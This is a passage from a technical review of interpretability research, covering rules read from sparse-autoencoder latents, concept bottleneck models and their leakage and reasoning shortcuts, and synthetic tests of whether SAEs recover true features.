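To find out why trees fail, Zhang compared each one with a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. A single tree reached an F1 of 0.9 for about 70% of latents in each dictionary. Only the forest reached it for another 13.3% of transcoder latents and 7.7% of SAE latents, so for these the statements were adequate but one tree was too simple. Neither reached it for 13.1% of transcoder latents and 20.0% of SAE latents. Zhang concludes that the main obstacle is missing vocabulary, although a forest of shallow trees could also fail on a rule involving many squares at once.

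The 70% figure overstates how many rules are readable, because most of the sixth-layer trees that pass 0.9 are so deep that Zhang does not consider them understandable. The network can also represent the board where few latents are clean. In the fifth layer, at most a tenth of the latents had a clean rule, but a linear probe read the state of each square with 98.0% accuracy.

Zhang also changed individual latents during a game to see whether the network's predictions would follow the rules. Six such interventions, all in the same game, included the following:

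- In the first layer, Zhang swapped the activations of the latents for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and that of a move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.
- In the fifth layer, setting nine latents about an enemy piece on position 8 to zero raised the probability of a move that is legal only without that piece from 0.02% to 7.37%. Moves that require the piece fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%, so the network had not fully "forgotten" it. The same kind of change in the third and fourth layers did almost nothing.
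- In the second layer, removing a latent with a complicated rule made the network better at the game at that point. The probability of legal moves rose from 75.1% to 91.4%.

Changing unrelated latents had almost no effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have produced these results. Zhang presents the results as case studies, and we cannot tell from them how many other latents have such effects.

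### Rules from co-occurrence

Rules between latents can also be estimated by counting. In *Soundness-Aware Level*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on seven language models that had not yet been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. If two latents tend to be active in texts where a third is also active, the three form a candidate rule, whose probability is the share of such texts. Under the printed formula, the premises are met if at least one of them is active, which is closer to OR than to the AND used in the paper's rules.

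Another language model then used the latents' names to label each rule as strict, plausible or noise. In Qwen-2.5-7B, strict rules mostly had high probabilities and noise rules low ones, while in Llama-3.1-8B all three groups had similar probabilities. The Soundness-Aware Level measures how much the probabilities differ between the groups.

The Soundness-Aware Level predicted how well each model did at mathematics after reinforcement learning. When Wu and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its error rate from the others, they explained 87% of the variation (R² = 0.87). But they had only seven models, and they did not change any latent to test for a causal link. The models' scores on a mathematics test before reinforcement learning predicted their final ranking slightly better, though the Soundness-Aware Level needs no answer key.

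The labels make the rules sound more like steps of a proof than they are. For example, one "strict" rule has the premises "the symbol ≡" and "a variable called a", and concludes "algebraic equations". These are reliably associated in mathematical text, but the premises don't prove the conclusion. Similarly, a latent named after a reasoning step may respond only to the cue words that usually accompany it.

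### Rules that a person writes

In all the work so far, researchers looked for rules that the network had already learned. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, use a network's latents as atoms for rules that a person supplies. Their running example is

Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge.

The method first links each concept to latents, using texts with the relevant tokens labeled. A concept can correspond to the latent whose average activation differs most between labeled and other tokens, to a weighted sum of several latents, or to a small decision tree over latents. A threshold chosen for balanced accuracy turns the result into a proposition. While the language model processes a text, a program collects the true propositions and applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows. To steer the model, the program then adds the directions of the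 inferred concepts to the model's representation.

One of the benchmarks, PrOntoQA, uses invented words so that a model cannot rely on facts learned in training. Given that Alex is a lempus, the program infers step by step that Alex is a vumpus, then a shumpus, an impus, a zumpus, and therefore not fast. It then steers the language model towards "True" when the question is whether Alex is not fast.

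The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models with and without the rules, and for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. In Rail2Country, a model has to match the colors of a train's cars to a flag. The harder version describes the colors indirectly, such as "colored like a tomato" for red. ProverQA contains logic problems in more natural language.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | With rules | Gemma 2 9B | With rules | GPT-4o |
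|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colors named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, colors described | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary models had to read PrOntoQA's facts and rules as text, whereas Helff and colleagues gave them to the program in logical form. The steered model received only the question, so it could not have deduced the answer by itself. Accuracy does not fall with the number of steps because a program that applies rules makes no more mistakes in five steps than in one. Helff and colleagues also picked the directions for "True" and "False" by hand.

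The experiment tests whether latents are good enough atoms for a logic program to use. They often are, even for "colored like a tomato". For abstract concepts, the choice of latents matters more than the logic. In a safety test with 14 categories of harmful text, the only rules were that each category is unsafe. Using the single most active latent for each category, without the rest of the method, gave a balanced accuracy of 57.9%. The full method reached 73.4% with one latent per category, 79.2% with several, and 83.0% with a decision tree. For misinformation, the tree reached only 62.0%.

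None of this is evidence that Llama or Gemma contains a rule about bridges or zumpuses. These rules only push the model towards an output, whereas the logic program of Padalkar and Gupta decides the output.

### Why a sum loses who did what

Like the bird rule, the Golden Gate rule does not require its atoms to describe the same thing, so a text from San Francisco, USA, about a bridge in Japan would satisfy it. A plain sum of directions has the same problem, because adding the directions for "Ann", "loves" and "Bob" gives the same vector whether Ann loves Bob or Bob loves Ann.

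In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It treats Ann and Bob as fillers and "the one who loves" and "the one who is loved" as roles, and binds each filler to its role by multiplication before adding anything up. Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 0) and the loved role (0, 1). Binding produces a table of numbers, a matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the filler's i-th number times the role's j-th number:

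```
Ann as lover     Bob as loved     Ann loves Bob
   | 1 0 |          | 0 0 |          | 1 0 |
   | 0 0 |    +     | 0 1 |    =     | 0 1 |

Bob as lover     Ann as loved     Bob loves Ann
   | 0 0 |          | 0 1 |          | 0 1 |
   | 1 0 |    +     | 0 0 |    =     | 1 0 |
```

The two sentences now have different matrices. Multiplying each matrix by the lover role (1, 0) picks out its first column, which represents the lover. The result is (1, 0), Ann, for the first sentence and (0, 1), Bob, for the second. The roles need not be at right angles. If the loved role were (1, 1) instead, multiplying by (1, −1) would still recover the lover, because the dot product of (1, −1) with the lover role is 1 and with the loved role is 0.

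One could also keep the plain sum and treat "Ann as lover" and "Ann as loved" as two unrelated atoms. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that a language would need an impractically large number of such atoms, one for every word in every grammatical position. Treating the atoms as unrelated would also hide that both concern Ann.

In 2019, Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks arrive at something like Smolensky's scheme on their own. They trained a second network to approximate a recurrent network's representations by binding fillers to roles. They had to choose the roles themselves, but in 2020 Paul Soulos and colleagues extended the method to learn the roles.

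Zhang and McCoy applied the approach to current language models. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, and analyzed the representation of the final period, which carries information about the whole sentence. Filler–role bindings explained over 60% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They could also calculate an SAE from the fitted bindings, without training one, that had one latent for each filler–role pair, such as "actor as subject". Across the three models, a latent was more active on a random sentence with its pair than on one without it 94.9% to 99.9% of the time.

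A good fit alone does not favor bindings over unrelated atoms, since a dictionary with a separate direction for each pair could fit the same sentences at least as well. Zhang and McCoy found stronger evidence in an exploratory test that left some filler–role pairs out of the fitting. The bindings still predicted the representations of sentences with those pairs, which unrelated atoms could not do. But the sentences all had the same structure, and the researchers assigned the roles by hand.

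### How models keep track of pairs

To answer "Who loves pie?" from the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie," a model must represent which subject goes with which object. Grammatical roles are not enough, because Pete and Ann are both subjects. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models add a shared tag, a binding ID, to the representations of a name and its attribute. Later work often found that the tag reflects order, so that the model locates "pie" in the second clause and returns the name from that clause.

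Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) show that this account fails for longer lists. They use two texts. The first is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea," followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea," followed by a question about what Ann loves. While the model processes the first text, they copy in the last token's representation from the second, just before the model retrieves the answer.

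| What the copied representation carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

With 20 clauses, Gemma-2-2B relied almost exclusively on position for the first and last clauses. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of its other answers came from neighboring clauses. The model made up for this by also using the name and the pointer. A formula combining all three predicted the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position works well at the ends of a list and much less well in the middle.

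Using the name in the question is closest to what "Loves(Ann, y)" means in logic, but it does not always work. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so in "Tim loves tea", the representation of "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that "Tim" can still serve as an address that a later token links to "tea". Therefore, a probe that finds no information about "tea" at "Tim" does not show that "Tim" has no part in the relation.

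Training also affects how a model binds. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The text-only models relied on position, which tends to fail on lists longer than those in training, while the image-trained models mostly matched content, even when the question was given as text.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, systematically varied the data used to train small networks on word puzzles. In "cat dog cat, sun moon", the next word is "sun" because the first and third words must match. In "cat dog dog, sun moon", it is "moon" because the second and third words must match. To test whether a network had an internal variable for the rule, they took its average representation of the third word under each rule and replaced one average with the other. They counted a flip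 if the network then completed the puzzle by the opposite rule.

With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, only 5% of puzzles flipped by the time the network had learned to solve them. With at least 500 words, or with 100 words and ten rules, nearly all did. In another test, half of the words appeared during training only in the positions of "cat" and "sun", and the other half only in the positions of "dog" and "moon". The networks solved new puzzles of this kind almost perfectly, but the flip rate was close to zero. The networks could have learned which words belong to which role without representing the rule, so correct answers alone are no evidence that a network uses roles.

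Li and Webb found a similar dependence on varied data when networks had to match names with attributes. Neither task required attention. A plain network without it also reached a flip rate of 100%, though how such a network stores the roles is still unknown.

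## Can a network be built to decide by named concepts?

Engineers can build a network to decide by concepts they name in advance. In a concept bottleneck model, a term Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the output depends only on a layer of named concepts. Unlike rules extracted from ordinary classifiers, these concepts are part of the decision, so a person can correct a wrong one and see the output change.

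### Two steps with names in between

The first part of the model, the encoder g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores ĉ. The second part, the head f, turns the scores into an output ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose a small model sorts photos into ducks and hawks using three concepts: webbed feet, flat bill and hooked bill. Its head computes 2 × webbed feet + 2 × flat bill for "duck" and 3 × hooked bill for "hawk". For a duck with its bill half under water, the encoder scores the three concepts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The model outputs "hawk" because the total is 1.8 for "hawk" and 1.4 for "duck". If a person sees that the bill isn't hooked and sets the hooked-bill score to 0, the output changes to "duck".

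Intervening on a concept can also give the model knowledge it lacks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the encoder and the head. In independent training, the encoder learns from concept labels, and the head learns from the true concepts instead of the encoder's scores. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by reducing λ × (concept error) + (output error). With λ = 0, training ignores the concept labels, so the scores need not match the concepts they are named after, and the model is an ordinary network.

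### Logic in place of a weighted sum

The head is usually a weighted sum, as in the duck example, because its weights are easy to read, but a weighted sum can't express some simple rules. *LogicCBMs* uses the example of the arctic fox, which has either white or brown fur. Suppose w₁ × white + w₂ × brown + t must be positive when exactly one of the two colors is present, and zero or negative otherwise. White alone requires w₁ + t > 0 and brown alone requires w₂ + t > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2t > 0. Having neither color requires t ≤ 0 and having both requires w₁ + w₂ + t ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2t ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and t works.

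An ordinary multilayer network could serve as the head, but it would be hard to read. The network in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2022) keeps the layers but restricts what enters them. For each class, it measures how strongly each concept connects to the rest of the network and converts these strengths into shares that add up to 1. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. It then divides each share by the largest, which gives 1, 0.14 and 0.14, and multiplies each concept's score by the corresponding result. Training penalizes the entropy of the shares, which is lowest when one concept has a share of 1.

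After training, a program rounds the scores and lists which combinations of concepts led to the class. Each combination becomes a clause, and OR joins the clauses as long as this makes the formula more accurate on held-out examples. Concepts with a value below 0.5, such as the two at 0.14, are left out of the formula, although they still have a small influence on the network. The table compares this network with an ordinary one that works directly on the input:

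| Task | Entropy-based network | Ordinary network | Formula agrees with entropy-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.05% | 77.81% | 79.11% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.51% | 94.53% | 90.90% |
| Even or odd digit | 99.81% | 99.72% | 99.63% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 92.95% | 93.10% | 99.86% |

Accuracy hardly drops, but for intensive care the formula disagrees with the network on about one patient in five. The agreement for birds may be less impressive than it looks, because if it was computed separately for each of the 200 species, a formula that is always false would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time.

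The Deep Concept Reasoner, introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), builds a new rule for each input, so a class doesn't need a single formula that covers every case. It represents each concept by a score and a vector. One small network uses the vector to determine whether the concept is relevant to the class, and another uses it to determine whether the concept should appear with NOT. The rule joins the relevant concepts by AND, and its truth value is the lowest value among its terms. For a fruit that scores 0.9 for yellow, 0.2 for round and 0.6 for soft, the rule for "banana" might be yellow AND NOT round. NOT round has a value of 0.8, which is lower than the 0.9 for yellow, so the rule's value is 0.8.

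Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. It was right on 97.4% of them, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition. It also found readable rules, such as "a 9 and an 8 make 17".

The weakness is that the networks that generate the rule use more information than the scores. For the same fruit, they could choose "yellow" to make "banana" true or "round" to make it false, so the choice of rule can determine the answer. One of the paper's experiments, on celebrity photos, suggests that the extra information matters. The concepts in the test only partly matched those in training, and models that used the scores alone did little better than chance, while the Deep Concept Reasoner still worked. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to the additional information in the vectors.

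*LogicCBMs*, from December 2025, goes back to fixed formulas and learns them with gates. Each gate computes a smooth version of a logical operation on two concept scores. The XOR gate ("exactly one of the two") computes a + b − 2ab, which gives 0.74 for scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Each unit learns a probability for each of 16 gates, multiplies each gate's result by its probability and outputs the largest product. A weighted sum of the units' outputs then gives the class. One unit for the grasshopper sparrow computes "mainly grey XOR olive belly".

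The model was 81.13% accurate on CUB, against 75.20% for a plain concept bottleneck model. On a set of animal photos, the gain was about one point (90.04% against 88.81%). Both comparisons are with other bottleneck models, so they don't show how much accuracy a network loses by deciding through concepts. When classes were built from known rules, such as "exactly one of sphere and cone", the gates recovered the rules exactly.

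On real photos, the formulas are harder to trust. Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so a pair may be in a formula by chance. With 8 simpler gates instead of 16, accuracy on CUB fell to 63.32%, well below that of the model without gates, even though a unit could still pass a single concept through unchanged. The gates may therefore affect training in ways mostly unrelated to the logic they express.

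Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, drop the weighted sum. Every neuron is an AND or an OR, and a weight A between −1 and 1 describes how a concept affects it. In an AND neuron, a positive A is the probability that the concept is required. If the concept is present with probability c, the requirement fails with probability A(1 − c), and the neuron multiplies the resulting terms, 1 − A(1 − c), together. A neuron for "green ball" has weights of 1 for green and for ball, and 0 for heavy, while one for "ball that is not green" has a weight of −1 for green. If the data do not record color, an extra learned factor can represent the chance that a ball is green.

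The resulting rules have the form IF … THEN. Trained only on final tic-tac-toe boards and whether X had won, the network found the winning lines. Perreault and colleagues also report that its rules are sparser than those of an earlier network of this kind. Their method is for tables, whose columns already have a meaning, so it doesn't address how to get reliable concepts from a photo.

### Concepts taken from the trained network

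Somebody has to choose the concepts for photos. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a dermatologist, who might suggest "clustered brown dots" for melanoma. But experts may leave out a concept the task requires or name one the photos do not show. Language models are a cheap substitute for experts, but for skin lesions they proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch", which a photo cannot show.

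De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, start from what a trained network has already learned. The method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's representation into latents, and a filter removes those that are almost never active.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 names each latent after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not.
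3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, half of which activate the latent.
4. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the original network's representation, and a weighted sum of its scores gives the class.

A latent's name is only a guess, so the third and fourth steps have the new layer learn to detect what the name describes, as judged by GPT-4.1, instead of copying the latent. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts.

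De Santis and colleagues also limit how many concepts a decision uses. They count how many are needed to cover 95% of all contributions to a class, ignoring signs, and bring the average down to five. The table gives accuracy under this limit:

| Photos | Original network | Concepts from the network | Best rival with concepts from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% |
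| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

The new model scores 3 to 7 points lower than the original. Corrections can work as intended. In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero produced the right diagnosis.

The comparison does not show whether such concepts are better than an expert's, because the competing methods used concepts from language models or from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Expert concepts are also easier to check, an advantage that accuracy does not measure. People have labeled CUB's attributes photo by photo, so anyone can check whether a "grey legs" score is right, whereas the only labels for a concept that comes from a latent are GPT-4.1's.

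*Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach, applying a sparse autoencoder to CLIP. It then has language models score the concepts and drops those with low scores, including concepts that describe the background. This filtering may give a better classifier, but if it removes "sky", the remaining concepts can't show that a network recognizes birds by the sky.

### What a score can carry besides its name

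Even with well-chosen concepts, a concept's score can carry information about something else. Suppose a model must tell ravens from crows, and one of its concepts is "female". The sexes look alike in both species, and half of each are female, so the most accurate score is 0.5 for every photo. Joint training can produce 0.51 for ravens and 0.49 for crows, which raises the average concept error (the cross-entropy) only from 0.6931 to 0.6933. A head that computes 1,000 × (score − 0.5) then gets 10 for every raven and −10 for every crow, so it classifies them perfectly using a concept unrelated to species.

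A concept's score can carry information that the concept doesn't name, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that recognized men partly by the name of a basketball team, which it had encoded in the concept "young". Parisini and colleagues point to the danger in medicine. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so training may encode this information in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

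Rounding the scores solves the problem only if the encoder also learns without the species labels, since 0.51 and 0.49 round to different values. Parisini and colleagues combined rounded scores with independent training and found almost no leakage on any dataset. Sequential training isn't enough, because the head can still learn to use any traces of the species in the scores.

To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare the mutual information I between score and label with that between true concept and label. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing by H(y), the total uncertainty about the label, gives

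concept-task leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

If ravens and crows are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. A bird's true sex gives 0 bits about its species and the leaky score gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, since the score for one concept can also carry information about another.

A model can be accurate and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a set of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept and label right. When the true concepts replaced the scores, one model remained as accurate as a head trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. Across eight datasets, the correlation between such drops and concept-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage rose when concepts were missing, when λ was small and when the head was too simple for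 the task. So if a weighted sum can't express "white XOR brown", training may encode the missing logic in the scores, and a head with logic gates might reduce leakage.

However, a low leakage score does not prove that a model is sound. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concept-task leakage for four designs, with one training run each. A plain bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label from the image. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another information-based measure, mostly on artificial data, and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information.

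De Santis and colleagues used a blunter test, replacing the concept names with random words. One existing method lets a concept be marked as present only in photos of the classes it was chosen for. With random words, this method matched the original network on CUB using one or two concepts per decision, because a label that appears on only one species is practically that species' name. In their own method, real concepts clearly beat random words at three to five concepts per decision, but there was little difference at ten or more. Even with few concepts per decision, random words did much better than chance.

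### Stopping the leak and what it costs

Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage indirectly, while *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) penalizes it during training. The penalty pushes each concept's internal value, before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1, towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Any other variation in that value, such as a small difference between ravens and crows, adds to the loss.

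The experiment left some known properties off the list of concepts and measured how much the model's representation still revealed about them, beyond what the true concepts reveal. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about these unlisted properties that the representation removes. The table compares leakage in a plain bottleneck model and in one under the strictest penalty.

| Images | Leakage, plain | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, strict |
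|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts gave little information about shape. The plain model's near-perfect accuracy therefore came mostly from information other than those concepts. On the other three, the penalty lowered task accuracy by 2 to 4 points and left much of the leakage in place. On CUB, the uncertainty is large enough that the fall from 3.8% to 2.4% may be partly chance. Concept accuracy barely changed on any of the three, so a user who checked only that would have seen little difference.

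Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On CUB with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy. A second model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the first.

Extra units can make corrections ineffective, because the head can predict without the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by adding a loss term that penalizes the model's error when all concept scores are replaced by their true values. The head then learns to predict what it can from the concepts and uses the extra units for the rest. The resulting model responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the independent model, close to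 the overlap of 4.5 between two independent models. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that corrections can be useful despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the model is readable. The 26-point gain in accuracy came through unnamed units, and 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. De Santis and colleagues raise the same objection to leaky models in general. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts can be explained only in part, so one may as well choose the more accurate model. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if the concepts are insufficient and nobody can add more, the task does not suit this kind of model. The choice depends on whether a user needs a full account of each decision or only a way to correct it.

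### Right answers from wrong concepts

Reasoning shortcuts, in which a network obeys its rules but its concepts have the wrong meaning, can occur even without leakage. Suppose each photo shows two lamps and the label is "exactly one lamp is on". Write a = 1 if the left lamp is on and b = 1 if the right one is on, so the label is a XOR b. Engineers build this rule into the network and train it on the labels alone. A network that learns both concepts inverted computes 1 − a and 1 − b:

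| a | b | Label a XOR b | 1 − a | 1 − b | Output of the inverted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is right in every row, because two values differ exactly when their opposites differ. More photos with the same kind of label can't reveal the error. The leakage measures can't detect it either, since 1 − a contains the same information as a.

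Correcting a score can reveal the inversion. When only the left lamp is on, the inverted network has the scores 0 and 1 and gives the right answer. If a person sees that the left lamp is on and changes the first score to 1, both scores are 1 and the output becomes wrong.

How much extra supervision rules out the shortcut depends on the network's design. Suppose one detector sees only the left lamp and computes u(a), and another sees only the right lamp and computes v(b). If every combination occurs in training, a perfect network must satisfy u(a) XOR v(b) = a XOR b, which is the same as

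u(a) XOR a = v(b) XOR b.

The left side depends only on a and the right side only on b, so both equal the same constant. If the constant is 0, both detectors are correct, and if it is 1, both are inverted. Labeling one lamp as on or off in a single photo is enough to tell which case holds.

If instead one encoder takes the whole photo as input, it can also mix up combinations. It may output "both on" for "both off", or "only the right lamp on" for "only the left lamp on", as long as the label stays the same. Each of the four combinations can be reported in two ways, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible encoders, only one of which is correct. Ruling out the other 15 requires four marked photos, one for each combination.

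A different task can help as much as concept labels. If the label is "both lamps are on" and each lamp has a separate detector, the network can predict every label correctly only if both detectors are correct. When both lamps are on, the label is 1, so both detectors must output 1. When only the left lamp is on, the label is 0, so the right detector must output 0 for a lamp that is off. Photos with only the right lamp on constrain the left detector in the same way. This argument needs photos with exactly one lamp on. If the lamps are always on or off together, one of the detectors can output 1 on every photo without causing an error.

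Sums of digits are similarly informative. If the same detector d reads both digits and the network adds the results, the correct sum for two copies of a digit a requires 2d(a) = 2a, so d must read every digit correctly. But the Deep Concept Reasoner also had to learn the rules, which makes the names arbitrary. Swapping "3" and "5" in the detector and in every rule leaves all the sums unchanged, so labels for the sums cannot determine which concept should be named "3".

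These proofs assume that the detectors respond only to the lamps or the digits. A real encoder can respond to anything that correlates with a concept in the training photos, even if people have labeled the concept in every photo. De Santis and colleagues call this a limitation of all concept bottleneck models, because there is no systematic way to check whether an encoder learned a concept as intended.

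## Do the recovered atoms match the true ones when the truth is known?

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a real network represents, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's latents are correct. Instead, they make the representations themselves. They choose the directions, add them up in random combinations, and train an SAE on the sums without giving it the directions. They can then compare what the SAE learned with the directions they chose.

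### Hiding directions and looking for them

Researchers call the hidden directions true features. They give the SAE one grade for reconstruction and another for recovery.

The grade for reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is a representation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average representation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs x̄ scores 0.

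A matching score based on cosine similarity measures recovery. For two directions of length 1, cosine similarity is their dot product, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true feature, a program finds the latent whose direction has the highest cosine with it. A large dictionary always contains something slightly similar, so a low cosine is weak evidence that the feature was recovered. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given feature.

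Researchers can compute explained variance for any network because it doesn't require knowing the true directions. But an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions, so high explained variance doesn't show that it has recovered the true ones.

Suppose 1% of inputs contain a beak, a claw or both. Of these inputs, 90% contain both, 5% only a beak and 5% only a claw. The two features are perpendicular unit vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the SAE has only one latent for the pair, the merged direction, (0.71, 0.71), gives the best reconstruction.

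| Input | Representation | Reconstruction | Energy (squared length) | Energy captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (90%) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Beak only (5%) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Claw only (5%) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

On average, the merged direction captures 1.85 of 1.90 units of energy, or 97%. The explained variance is also about 97%, because both features are absent from most inputs, so the average representation is close to zero. But the merged direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with each true feature.

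The latent's activation is 1.41 when both features are present and 0.71 when only one is. The atom means "beak OR claw" with a threshold of zero and "beak AND claw" with a threshold of 1, but no threshold makes it mean "beak".

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how often this happens. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made representations in which 20 features were active on average. They set the SAEs to match these numbers, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input.

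The study compared the Top-K SAE with three newer types. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the highest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned activation threshold. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the input with only its first few latents, then with a larger set, and so on, which pushes common features into the earliest latents.

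When every feature was equally common, the three newer SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a guess, and a slightly odd one, since the true number of active features varied from input to input.

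In the other setting, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. The most common appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Although all four types of SAE now explained the same share of the variance (71%), the Top-K SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

Almost all the recovered features were common ones, so the failure is less complete than it sounds. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learns only the common features can explain most of what happens in a typical input. But it is a poor tool for finding rare concepts, which may be the ones a user most wants to find.

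### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

On a real language model there are no true features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores could at least distinguish a properly trained SAE from a partly random one. They made three partly random versions. In the first, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In the second, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

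They scored each SAE in four ways:

- Reconstruction is explained variance.
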